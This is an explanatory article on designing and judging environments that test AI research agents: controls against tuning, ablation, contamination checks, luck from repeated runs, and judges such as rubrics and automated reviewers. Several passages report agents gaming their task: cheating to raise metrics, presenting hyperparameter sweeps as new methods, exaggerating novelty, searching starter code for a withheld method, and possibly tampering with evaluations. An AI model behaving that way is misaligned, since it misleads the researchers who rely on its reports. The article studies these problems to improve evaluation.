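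Fast feedback also does not make all models equally good. The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents fast feedback but no internet access in a contest to improve optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training. It found large gaps between models in which experiments they chose and how carefully they carried them out. The company doubts that methods from such a contest would necessarily work in large training runs. A quick test favours ideas whose benefits appear early, and some important ideas only help at scales too large for a quick test.

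Fast feedback can also mislead an agent. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which the agents' metrics often missed the purpose of the task, and the agents sometimes cheated brazenly to raise them. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. The problem is worse when there is no adequate metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. There is no test set for checking an estimate of how likely a future system is to be safe, and mistakes in the estimate may not show up until someone has relied on it.

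## How can an environment tell a new method from careful tuning?

An agent can raise a score without a new idea. In the invented task, it might get from 60 to 62 by finding a better learning rate, training for longer, or repeating the same run with different seeds until one scored well. A larger model would also help, if the rules allowed one. Some of these changes are useful to anyone who wants a better model, but they are weak evidence that an agent could find something like SDPO. Even Sol's small gain in InnovationEval seems to have come from borrowed methods. Builders can prevent many of these shortcuts by restricting what an agent may change. They can also remove the agent's idea afterwards and check whether the gain disappears.

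### What an agent finds when it can change anything

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, has very few restrictions. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. According to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* from Garry's List, every run lasts exactly five minutes, so the agent can do about 100 experiments overnight.

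In one two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. The newsletter writer adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

Most of the changes were to settings. A chart of 83 experiments, 15 of which produced a change worth keeping, includes a longer period of falling learning rates at the end of training and a halved batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). Smaller batches fit more updates into a five-minute run, so the best batch size for a longer run may be different. One change the agent kept only replaced the random seed 42 with 137.

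Letting an agent rewrite any part of the code doesn't ensure that it will do more than tune hyperparameters. When a commenter dismissed this kind of work as reinvented hyperparameter tuning, Karpathy replied that the agent learns as it goes and can change any of the code, but that it defaults to something like tuning unless its instructions are more specific. A critic answered that, in practice, standard tuning software would have found most of the changes much faster.

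An agent that keeps every change that sets a new best score will keep some useless ones. If none of the 83 changes had any effect, about four would still set a record by luck. The agent kept 15, which suggests that much of the improvement was real, as does the speed-up on the larger model. But adlrocha notes that some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and quotes Karpathy as calling them "fragile".

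### How MLS-Bench restricts the agent

In May 2026, Lyu, Yang and colleagues released *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark meant to reward only new methods. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas, including language models, robotics, computer vision and weather forecasting. In each task, the agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimiser or the loss function.

Unlike ResearchGym, which withholds the best published method, MLS-Bench gives the agent complete code and results for several human-made methods, usually at least three, including the strongest that the team could reproduce. An agent that only remembers a known method is therefore unlikely to beat these baselines. Under the instructions, the agent must produce a new algorithm, and hyperparameter tuning and cosmetic changes to a baseline do not count.

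The agent can edit code, run a test, undo an edit or submit an earlier result. In the main experiments, it had 20 actions and at most three tests per task, with no web search. Several controls limit what it can gain by other means:

| Control | Shortcut it closes | Legitimate research it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit only the component under study | Changing the evaluation or unrelated code | A new data pipeline, a changed objective in an architecture task, or an idea that spans several components |
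| Training length and batch size must stay within fixed ranges | Training for longer | Methods that need a different schedule or batch size |
| The model has a maximum number of parameters | Using a larger model | Methods that add parameters but little computation |
| Each method runs on at least three datasets, environments or model sizes | Tuning to one test | Methods that are useful for only one kind of data |
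| Noisy tasks use several seeds | Submitting a lucky run | Experiments too expensive to repeat |

The editable region is the most important of these controls and the hardest to get right. Lyu and colleagues make it just wide enough for an agent to implement every established strong method for the problem. They test this by implementing each baseline inside the region, and they revise the task if any baseline falls short of its published performance. This is a good check that known methods fit, but a new method might still require changes outside the region.

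One MLS-Bench task is to find a better way of computing advantages when training a language model to reason. Its baselines include GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which need only arithmetic on the rewards, whereas SDPO puts feedback into the model's context and runs the model a second time. If agents can edit only the code for that arithmetic, an agent that thought of SDPO could not implement it in this task.

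The region also leaves room for tuning, because the same setting can be a detail in one task and the method itself in another. A learning-rate schedule is part of an optimiser, so agents can change it in the optimiser task. In a task on generating robot actions, the agent is supposed to change only which standard sampling procedure is used and how many steps it takes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried several combinations and submitted one with three steps. Experts among the paper's authors called this a hyperparameter sweep and said it was the expected outcome of such a narrow region. A gain on that task would come from the right component, as the controls are meant to ensure, but it would not be a new method.

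When Lyu and colleagues removed the limit on parameters from four vision and reinforcement-learning tasks, some submissions beat the best human method by using larger models, although average scores did not consistently rise. But a limit on parameters does not limit computation. It could rule out a "mixture of experts", a common design that stores many parameters and uses only a few for each input, while it would allow a model that applies the same parameters several times, as long as the run finished within the time limit.

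Testing on several datasets or environments matters most when an agent searches for a long time. The team ran an evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far, and showed the model results from only two of three settings. Scores on those two held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. In the main experiments, where agents had only three tests, most models instead narrowed the gap between the ordinary settings and one chosen to be unlike them.

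All 140 tasks together take about 700 H100-hours, less than a quarter of what a single agent had in InnovationEval. Lyu and colleagues reduced the scale of some experiments, but only if the baselines still came out in their published order. A new method could pass on these tasks and still lose its advantage in a larger model, and a method that helps only at large scale would fail.

### From raw results to one score

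In another robotics task, a trained planner proposes movements for three simulated robots, and the agent has to improve how the planner steers towards high-reward movements. One baseline uses a second network to estimate how good each plan is, and another gives the planner a target reward as an input. The agent can change the networks, the steering and how the program picks a plan, but not the data or the evaluation.

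Gemini combined the two baselines and had the second network choose among 64 candidate plans. It scored 0.964 on a hopping robot, 0.785 on a walking one and 0.442 on a running one, the best result of any agent on this task. The experts praised its careful engineering but regarded the method as a recombination of existing ones.

To compare tasks, the evaluator converts each raw result x to a scale on which the worst baseline, f, gets 0 and the best baseline, r, gets 0.5. If the measure has a known limit b, such as 100% accuracy, the limit gets 1:

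s = ((x − f) / (b − f))^γ, where γ = log 0.5 / log((r − f) / (b − f))

If there is no limit, the evaluator uses an S-shaped curve, with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)):

s = 2σ((x − f) / λ) − 1, where λ = (r − f) / log 3

The evaluator averages the measures within each setting and then takes the geometric mean across settings, as Chen and colleagues did across benchmarks. This way, a method that fails on one robot can't make up for it by doing well on the other two.

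The formula with a limit can exaggerate small gains. Suppose the worst and best baselines were the invented task's two human methods, which score 60 and 64. An agent that reached 60.6 would have closed 15% of the gap between them, which would be worth 7.5 points out of 100 on a straight-line scale. The formula without a limit gives it 8 points, but the other formula, with a limit of 100, gives it 28. Under that same formula, a single lucky run of the worst baseline, one standard deviation above its average, would get 31. So an agent with 30 points, compared with 50 for the best baseline, may have achieved very little, and averaging over seeds is essential.

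### What the scores show about tuning

The table gives average scores across the 12 areas, after an agent's first test and for its final submission.

| Method | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human baseline | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

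The human score is below 50 because different baselines often win on different measures. An agent that ignored the instructions and submitted the best baseline unchanged would have scored about 42.6, more than any of the five models. These scores can't distinguish a copied method from a new one of similar quality, so only results above the best baseline are good evidence of progress. Some results met this standard. Opus beat the human average in robotics and in optimisation, where it scored 50.1 against 41.3.

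Newer systems do much better. In *JANUS*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested agents in October on a 30-task subset of the benchmark. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.8 and beat every human baseline on 53% of the tasks. Combining Codex with JANUS, a system that predicts which experiments are worth running, raised those figures to 49.8 and 63%. The harness also made a large difference, since with the same DeepSeek model, Karpathy's autoresearch scored 25.9 and JANUS scored 41.1.

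These agents were limited to five hours per task on one processor rather than to three tests, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from May. Five hours also allows a lot of tuning inside the editable region. Liu and colleagues checked for imitation and found that JANUS performed well even when its code resembled the weaker baselines. This is evidence against copying, but a well-tuned variant of a weak method could produce the same pattern.

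Lyu and colleagues tested the difference between tuning and invention more directly. On four tasks, they asked agents either for a new algorithm or for the best engineering. Opus and Gemini each did about equally well under both instructions. The weaker models did better when they were free to tune, especially after several rounds of testing. The abstract's claim that current agents find tuning easier than invention is too broad, because the two strongest models showed little difference and four tasks is a small sample.

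The experts' reading of the submissions supports the claim better. They found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. Opus favoured careful tuning, GPT-5.4 had the most unusual ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty, and DeepSeek and Qwen usually presented a hyperparameter search as a new method. A comparison of the code also supports the claim, since submissions that resembled stronger baselines scored higher. This relationship was statistically significant for the three lowest-scoring models.

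A language model can't simply replace these experts by rating each method's novelty. *MLRC-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of seven research competitions, found that such ratings did not match how well the methods performed. The ratings may have been inaccurate, or the novel methods may have performed badly. Either way, an environment needs to measure novelty and performance separately.

The restrictions do not seem to have held back the models of early 2026. When Lyu and colleagues gave the models a wider editable region, the models often used it for unrelated changes that made their results worse. On five language-model tasks, the researchers let agents spread the computing time of two full runs over as many as 20 smaller experiments, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Stronger agents would probably use the same freedom better, so the restrictions may exclude more good research as agents improve.

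### Removing the idea and running the experiment again

The most direct way to find out whether an idea caused a gain is ablation, which means removing the idea, keeping everything else the same, and running the experiment again. Ablation can show that an idea works, but not that it is new.

Suppose an agent in the invented task reaches 63 with a new loss function and a new learning rate, and credits the loss function. Running all four combinations might give these averages:

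| | Old learning rate | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss function | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| New loss function | 60.5 | 63.0 |

The new loss function adds half a point with either learning rate, so tuning produced the other five-sixths of the improvement. If the environment had measured only the final score, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from the loss function.

Many MLS-Bench submissions need this kind of ablation test. In a task on the internal representations of a robot-control model, Qwen's new layer combined two existing normalisation methods with adjustable centring, learned weights and a final rescaling. The layer visibly improved the results for one of the robots, but any one of those parts might have been responsible. Ablation can also explain failures. GPT-5.4 devised a way to train a language model so that it would lose less accuracy when its weights were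 rounded to a few bits. The final evaluation discarded the rounding scales learned during training, and the results were weak. The experts said that without a controlled ablation, they could not tell whether the method or the evaluation had caused the weak results.

Ablation takes a lot of compute when the effect is small. With seed noise of 0.8 points, an agent would need about 20 runs of each version for a half-point difference to be twice its standard error. If each run took 24 GPU-hours, as in the SDPO experiments, the 40 runs would use about a third of an agent's budget in InnovationEval.

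A fair comparison also requires tuning both methods. If the agent tunes the learning rate for its new loss function but not for the old one, the old one will look worse than it is. Removing one part of a method can also mislead, because the parts can depend on one another. For example, removing SDPO's slow-changing self-teacher could ruin a run and make that detail look like the main discovery.

MLS-Bench automates a coarse form of ablation. Everything outside the editable region stays the same, so comparing a submission with a baseline shows the effect of the agent's whole edit. The benchmark doesn't remove the claimed idea and rerun the rest, so the score doesn't show which part of the edit was responsible. In InnovationEval, people had to work out by hand which parts of the agents' methods mattered.

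A program could do more of this if it knew which lines of code implemented the idea. DiscoGen already divides algorithms into modules, so a judge could swap each of the agent's modules for the standard one and run the test again. The agent could also be required to include a switch that turns its idea off. In training, however, rewarding a large drop in performance when the idea is off would encourage the agent to make that version as bad as possible, so the judge would also have to check that it still performs as well as a properly tuned baseline.

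## How do builders check that a score does not come from known methods?

An ablation can show that an idea caused a gain, but the agent may have seen that idea in its training data. Builders have several ways to check for such contamination (the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data), but most are better at detecting it than at ruling it out. A high score may also come from luck or from an ordinary method that is good enough to pass.

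### Dates, questions and transcripts

The easiest check is to compare the paper's date with the model's knowledge cutoff, because a paper written after the cutoff can't be in the model's training data. But the result holds only for that model. The method that Owen and Bye withheld was new to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 but probably not to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the same environment probably no longer tested whether the newer models could discover it.

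Cutoffs can mislead even for the older models. Researchers often discuss an idea in talks, drafts and closely related papers before they publish it, so a model's training data may contain most of a method that was published after the cutoff. The stated cutoff also describes only the main body of training data, and companies may add newer text in later stages of training.

Builders can ask the model about the method, which can reveal knowledge that comparing the paper's publication date with the model's training cutoff doesn't. A name like "Self-Distillation Policy Optimization" nearly describes the method, so a model that has never seen the paper could guess well. A better question asks for something the name doesn't reveal, such as what made the training stable. Builders can also ask about a method that doesn't exist, to see how convincing a made-up answer from the model can be.

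When a model is asked about a paper by name, a correct and detailed answer is strong evidence that it knows the paper. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may still use the paper's idea when it works on the problem.

Builders can check the rollout transcript for signs of known methods. This helped when Astra searched InnovationEval's starting code for "SDPO". Searching a transcript for a name takes almost no effort, but an agent can use a remembered idea without writing its name.

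Builders can also compare the agent's code with published code. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) did this for 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts predictive-modelling competitions. Many winning solutions are public, so the team used a plagiarism detector to compare each submission with the contest's top 50 public programs. They disqualified any attempt that was more than 60% similar to one of those programs, pending further review. None of the medal-winning submissions was plagiarised.

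They also required every prediction to come from a model the agent had built, because an agent might have memorized the answers. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model (the version before post-training) reproduced several rows of a well-known dataset about Titanic passengers after seeing the first few.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of a high-level strategy is difficult to detect. An agent that remembers how the winner approached a problem can write entirely new code for the same approach. This matters more in a research environment than on Kaggle, because the strategy is what the builders have withheld.

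### Do scores fall for newer papers?

If agents rely on memory, they should do worse on recent papers, because there has been less time for tutorials, discussions and copies of the code to appear. Falck and colleagues found this pattern in Replica, where every agent tended to score lower on more recent papers.

Models may find recent papers harder to replicate because their training data contains less information about them. Recent papers also tend to use more computing power, so it is harder to design a smaller experiment that fits into an hour on a seventh of a processor. The subject matter probably contributes too, because papers on language models were among the hardest to replicate and those on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest.

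The decline was steepest for Qwen3.6-27B, the model later trained on Replica to become Faraday. This fits either explanation, because a small model has probably memorized less about recent papers but may also be worse at deciding which parts of a large experiment to cut.

Falck and colleagues have no doubt that frontier models have trained on some of Replica's papers, including their figures. They don't see this as a problem, because Replica is meant to test the process of replication. Nobody recorded the work that produced the original figures, so no model can have trained on it, and the original researchers usually had different amounts of time and computing power.

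This is a good argument that agents can't replay the original research from memory, but it isn't a measurement. Replica's papers are well known, and other people have written about many of them and reimplemented their methods. A model that remembers this material could fill in details missing from the paper without running the experiments that Replica is supposed to encourage. In its first explanation for the decline, the team also assumes that knowing a paper raises the score. So even if contamination doesn't make the tasks worthless, it could make an agent look like a better experimenter than it is.

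Comparing models with different training cutoffs would help separate memory from computing power. Suppose a newer model beats an older one by 0.05 points on papers that both could have seen, and by 0.12 on papers published between their cutoffs. The extra 0.07 would probably come from memory, because both models face the same computing limits on each paper. But the newer model could also be better at modern subjects, so the comparison would work best if both sets of papers covered similar topics.

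Giving agents enough computing power for the original experiment would also weaken the rival explanation. Falck and colleagues did this for eight papers, three of which came out after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested. But each agent had only one rollout per paper, so the sample is too small to show whether memory affected the results.

### Disguising the task

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of memory more directly in 2024. They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest. A language model tends to give higher probabilities to the tokens of a text it has trained on. For a document with T tokens, they defined familiarity as the average of these probabilities:

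F = (1/T) Σ p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The builders calculated how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which winners usually wrote to explain their methods. GPT-4o did not score higher on the contests that were more familiar to its base model.

The team then rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to hide where they came from, removing the contest's name and every reference to Kaggle. An agent that recognised a contest and recalled its solution should have done worse on the disguised version, but GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of its attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones.

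These results suggest that contamination mattered little for GPT-4o, but they can't exclude a moderate effect. GPT-4o won few medals under either condition, and the standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points. Rewriting the contest descriptions could have lowered its medal rate by about 2.4 points, or more than a quarter of its medals, without producing a statistically significant difference. An agent might also have recognised a contest from its data, which the rewriting left unchanged. And popular contests may be both more familiar and harder to win, which would hide some of the benefit of familiarity.

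The team could not evaluate another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google's system repeatedly flagged its outputs as recitation and blocked them. The filter may have been oversensitive, or the model may have been reproducing text from its training data.

Chan and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for future models. This caution seems right, because an agent must be fairly capable to benefit much from a memorized winning strategy. GPT-4o may have memorized strategies that it couldn't carry out. The newer models tested in InnovationEval made better use of what they had memorized, although they still fell short of the published result.

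Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat the familiarity test on current commercial models, because it requires token probabilities from the base model. Chan and colleagues had access to one at OpenAI. Anyone can repeat the disguise test, but builders of newer research environments seem to have put more effort into finding recent papers and withholding their methods. Falck and colleagues came closest to a disguise test when they altered papers for Replica, changing the dataset or a claim in each.

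A research task is also harder to disguise than a contest. In a task about training methods, the names of the baselines may reveal which line of research the missing method came from, but a human researcher would have those names too. If the score falls after a builder removes them, the agent may have lost a cue to its memory or just some useful background. Disguising a second set of tasks, from papers too recent for the model to know, could help the builder tell which. Any drop on those tasks must come from the lost background, so a larger drop on the older tasks would suggest that the agent had relied on memory.

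Even a perfect disguise only tests whether the agent recognises the particular problem. The agent can still apply a standard method that works on many problems.

### Entering known methods in the contest

Builders can check whether standard methods are enough to pass by running them in the environment themselves. In the invented task, the baseline scores 60 and the withheld method scores 64. Suppose the builders set the pass mark at 62 and try several other published methods before testing any agent. If one of these averages 62.3, an agent can pass without a new idea, so the builders need to raise the pass mark or drop the task.

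Unlike memory probes, this check works without anyone knowing what is in a model's training data. If no known method passes, an agent can't pass by remembering one. A task that a known method does pass is a poor test of discovery, even for a model that has never encountered that method.

The most systematic check is in MLS-Bench, where Lyu and colleagues entered at least three human-made methods in each of 140 tasks. The best of these methods scores 0.5 on each measure, so an agent that scores higher has beaten all of them. Goldie and colleagues also entered standard algorithms in some of their generated tasks, and those algorithms did better than the agents.

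MLE-bench compares agents with a much larger field of human competitors, using the leaderboard from each Kaggle contest. In contests with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% earn at least a bronze medal. But those competitors could use existing methods, and many presumably did. Chan and colleagues found that agents could score well in contests where well-known approaches worked. A medal therefore shows that an agent can compete with skilled people, but it is weak evidence that the agent had a new idea.

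Old leaderboards also become easier to beat. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent entering a contest from several years ago can use methods invented since. A pass mark that once required original work may later require only a standard software library. The same will happen to research environments, so builders should run the latest published methods on them before each new round of testing.

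As in an ablation, the comparison is fair only if builders tune the known methods as carefully as the agent tunes its own. The check also covers only the methods that builders think of. An agent may remember an obscure paper, or combine two known methods that the builders never tested together. The compute needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and running each pair once would take 1,080 GPU-hours at 24 GPU-hours per run, as in the experiments that introduced SDPO. Builders can use less compute by having a strong agent look for the best combination it can make from published work, with internet access and instructions not to invent anything. If that agent passes, the task doesn't need a new idea.

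### The best of many identical runs

A known method, or no method at all, can also pass by luck if the agent gets enough attempts. Suppose an agent trains the invented task's unchanged baseline n times and reports only the best result. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

E[best] = μ + cₙσ, where cₙ = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability of a result below z. The best of n results is z when any one of the n runs lands at z and the other n − 1 land below it. The integral averages z over these possibilities.

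For ten runs, cₙ is 1.54. With seed noise of 0.8 points, the best run should therefore score 1.54 × 0.8 = 1.2 points above the mean, which is 31% of the withheld method's improvement.

| Identical runs | Expected lead over the mean, in standard deviations | Lead in points | Apparent normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
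| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The lead grows slowly, but with a hundred runs, about as many as InnovationEval's budget allowed, an agent could appear to have made half of the human discovery.

An agent can get a lucky score without deliberately repeating runs. If it tries 100 different changes in good faith and none has any effect, the best result will look as good as the best of 100 identical runs. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this problem. Identical code will then return an identical score, but even a trivial edit can change the course of training and produce a new random result.

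MLE-bench shows how much counting only the best of several attempts can raise an agent's score. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and 34.1% with the best of eight. GPT-4o won about half as many medals as o1-preview with one attempt, but reached 17.0% with the best of six. Some of this increase comes from real differences between attempts, because an agent may choose a better approach the second time. But comparing GPT-4o's best of six with o1-preview's single attempt would make the two models look equally good.

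Builders can correct for this by letting the agent choose one final submission and then retraining it with fresh seeds. The lucky baseline's expected score drops back to 60, because nobody selected the new runs for their results. Averaging several runs then makes the estimate more precise. With five runs, the standard error is 0.8 / √5, or 0.36 points. The judge would need about eight runs for a true improvement of 0.6 points (a normalised gain of 0.15) to be two standard errors above a precisely known baseline.

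The agent must not be able to try again after seeing these results. Otherwise it would again be choosing the best of many scores, only with a test that takes more resources to run.

An agent that compares a hundred methods on the same problems may pick one that happens to suit those problems, and retraining that method with new seeds will not reveal this. The final test therefore needs new problems as well as new seeds, and the builders have to hide both from the agent until it has finished.

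Kaggle splits its leaderboard for much the same reason. Competitors get feedback from a public leaderboard while they work, and a private one determines the final ranking. Chan and colleagues found that some submissions had overfitted to the public leaderboard, so they used the private one for MLE-bench. Their agents could check whether a submission's format was valid, but the checker didn't give them a score.

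MLS-Bench gives agents more feedback, but it allows at most three tests, so an agent can gain little by picking its luckiest result. If each test in the invented task averaged three seeds, choosing the best of three tests would add about 0.4 points by luck, or a tenth of the human improvement. Scoring each method in several settings reduces this advantage further, because a method that gets lucky in one setting would need to get lucky in the others too.

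A sealed test with fresh seeds can show that an improvement is real, but a method the agent remembers from a good paper will also pass it easily. Builders therefore still need to run known methods through the same test and look for signs that the agent recalled its method.

### When test tasks become training data

Once an environment is published, later models can learn from it. By autumn 2026, two papers had reported results on MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset of MLS-Bench that takes only 99 H100-hours to run, for systems tested after MLS-Bench material was used in training.

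In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained "critics", language models that predict whether a proposed change will improve a machine-learning program. Testing a change requires training a model, so a good critic can save a lot of computing power. The team collected about 28,000 proposed changes, each with its measured outcome, from MLS-Bench and MLE-Dojo, a collection of engineering tasks.

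Bai and colleagues then used the critics on MLS-Bench-Lite. At each step, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed 16 ideas, the critic chose the most promising one, and the agent tested only that idea. On roughly a third of the tasks, the critic had already trained on results from the same task. They therefore also report an average for the 20 tasks they had kept out of training.

| Who chose the idea to test | Average across research areas | Average on the 20 held-out tasks |
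|---|---|---|
| No critic | 38.8 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| Small Qwen model, untrained | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| The same model, trained as a critic | 41.5 | 34.2 |

Memory of particular tasks probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the trained critic also helped on held-out tasks. The fairest way to measure what training added is to compare the trained critic with the untrained Qwen model, which it beat by 2.3 points overall and 1.7 on the held-out tasks. The paper's largest gain was on language-model tasks, where the score rose from 18.0 without a critic to 32.6 with the trained one. Almost none of that gain came from training, since the untrained model reached 32.5.

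The held-out tasks are still not entirely independent, because they come from the same benchmark as some of the training material. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls it "in-benchmark generalization" when training on duplicates of some test items improves performance on other items from the same benchmark. The paper also covers semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words, so a simple search for copied text could miss them. In MLS-Bench, a model might learn which kinds of edits usually work within the benchmark's restrictions, which would help it on tasks it had never seen.

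The overlap is harder to assess in the other paper, *MLToolBench*. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 80 synthetic tasks to use diagnostic tools, such as checks for missing data. They present MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset of MLS-Bench, as an external evaluation, but they say in an appendix that some of the synthetic training templates draw on MLS-Bench task sources. The agent's average score on the subset rose from 12.8 to 24.6, and they report no separate figure for tasks unrelated to the templates.

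Comparing training methods gives a rough idea of how much the overlap might matter. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same synthetic tasks scored 18.1, while one trained with the team's new method scored 24.6. Both agents had the same exposure to MLS-Bench material, so the overlap is a less likely explanation for this 6.5-point difference than for the full 11.8-point rise. The overlap could still explain the difference, because a better training method might also learn more from the leaked material.

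The two papers share several authors, so they don't show that the practice is widespread. Both disclose the overlap, but other teams may not disclose it or even know about it. This matters to anyone who uses the subset to compare systems, including Liu and colleagues, whose main evaluation of JANUS used the same 30 tasks. Systems trained on outcomes from MLS-Bench should not be ranked with systems that had no exposure to it unless the ranking includes a warning.

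Keeping the tasks secret avoids much of this. Sherburn (2026) has not released the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models design and interpret experiments. He reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The secrecy makes contamination a less likely explanation for this result, but it also prevents outsiders from testing whether known methods do as well.

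Builders could get some of the benefits of both publishing tasks and keeping them secret by releasing each set when they replace it with a new one. Outsiders could then test known methods on the retired tasks while builders keep the current ones secret.

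## Who can judge research when no single number settles it?

Fresh seeds and hidden tests are useful only when the research ends in a score. An agent might instead explain why a training method fails, or argue that a popular measurement is misleading. Someone then has to decide whether the argument is right and whether it matters. Builders have used four kinds of judge for agents' research:

| Judge | Cost | Consistency | Openness to gaming |
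|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Low, once the experiment has run | High for the same output, though seed noise remains | Agents can tune to the metric, keep lucky runs or tamper with the evaluation |
| Language model with a rubric | Tens of dollars per attempt, plus the work of writing the rubric | Fairly good when each criterion is narrow | Agents can write code and reports that only appear to meet the criteria |
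| Automated or human reviewer | Low for a model, hours of skilled work for a person | Often poor | Polished writing, invented results and repeated submissions can all help |
| Authors of the original work | Days of scarce experts' time | Mostly unmeasured | Hard to fool about the subject, but the authors may favour their own approach |

### Hundreds of small questions

A large judgement is easier to automate when people divide it into small ones. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML, working from scratch without the original code. Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree is the replication of the paper's main contributions, which branches into individual results and then into smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have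 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves.

The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Every item higher up gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of each item below and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose an agent has to replicate the paper behind the invented task. The rubric has two branches, a comparison with the standard training method (weight 3) and an ablation (weight 1). Each branch has three leaves, one for each of PaperBench's types of requirement:

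| Leaf | Weight | Comparison | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements the experiment correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The experiment runs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The results match the paper's | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch score | | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The final score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 4, or about 44%, although the agent hasn't reproduced any results. Starace and colleagues give this partial credit deliberately, so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. A score of 21% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent replicated a fifth of a paper's findings.

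Before grading, the benchmark's builders copy the agent's code to a fresh machine and run it from the beginning, which helps the judge distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in. Another version of the benchmark skips this step and grades only the code, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. Reading the code is a poor substitute for running it, since scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48 for OpenAI's o1.

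The judge is a language model, o3-mini, which grades one leaf at a time after choosing the ten most relevant files. To test it, people graded attempts at five papers by hand. The judge's F1 score against their grades was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The judge cost about $66 per attempt, while a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one. Using o1 instead raised the F1 score by only 0.01 but increased the cost to $830 per attempt.

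As with Replica's judge, averaging won't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring tidy code too highly. Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on submissions designed to fool it, leaving that to later work.

Each rubric also took several weeks to write with one of the paper's original authors, which helps explain why Replica's builders had a language model write theirs.

PaperBench's published scores are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the main experiment with 21.0%. o1 achieved the highest average, 26.0%, when given 36 hours and a harness that prevented it from stopping early. On three of the papers, people with or studying for PhDs in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 reached 26.6%. Both models date from 2024, and Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now reproduce published research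 far better than they did two years ago.

### A reviewer that sees only the paper

A rubric like PaperBench's requires someone to know the results in advance. For original research, builders have borrowed the conference method of having someone review the finished paper.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ResearchArena, which gives agents only a broad topic, such as computer vision or operating-system design. The agents choose a question, run the experiments and write a paper. Three agents each attempted 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers.

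An automated reviewer from Stanford then read the papers, without seeing any code, and scored them on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45. The reviewer's average for human submissions to ICLR 2025 was 5.42, so the agent appeared to write papers as good as a typical researcher's. But Zhang and colleagues also checked how well the reviewer separated 100 accepted human papers from 100 rejected ones:

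| | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 5.59 | 5.34 | 0.25 |
| Human reviewers | 6.54 | 5.02 | 1.52 |

The automated scores vary so much among both accepted and rejected papers that, if each group's scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Matching the human average on this scale is therefore weak evidence of quality.

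The comparison is somewhat unfair to the automated reviewer, because the conference used the human scores to make its decisions. Those decisions are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. No reviewer could predict such decisions very accurately, but one that barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones still shouldn't be the only judge.

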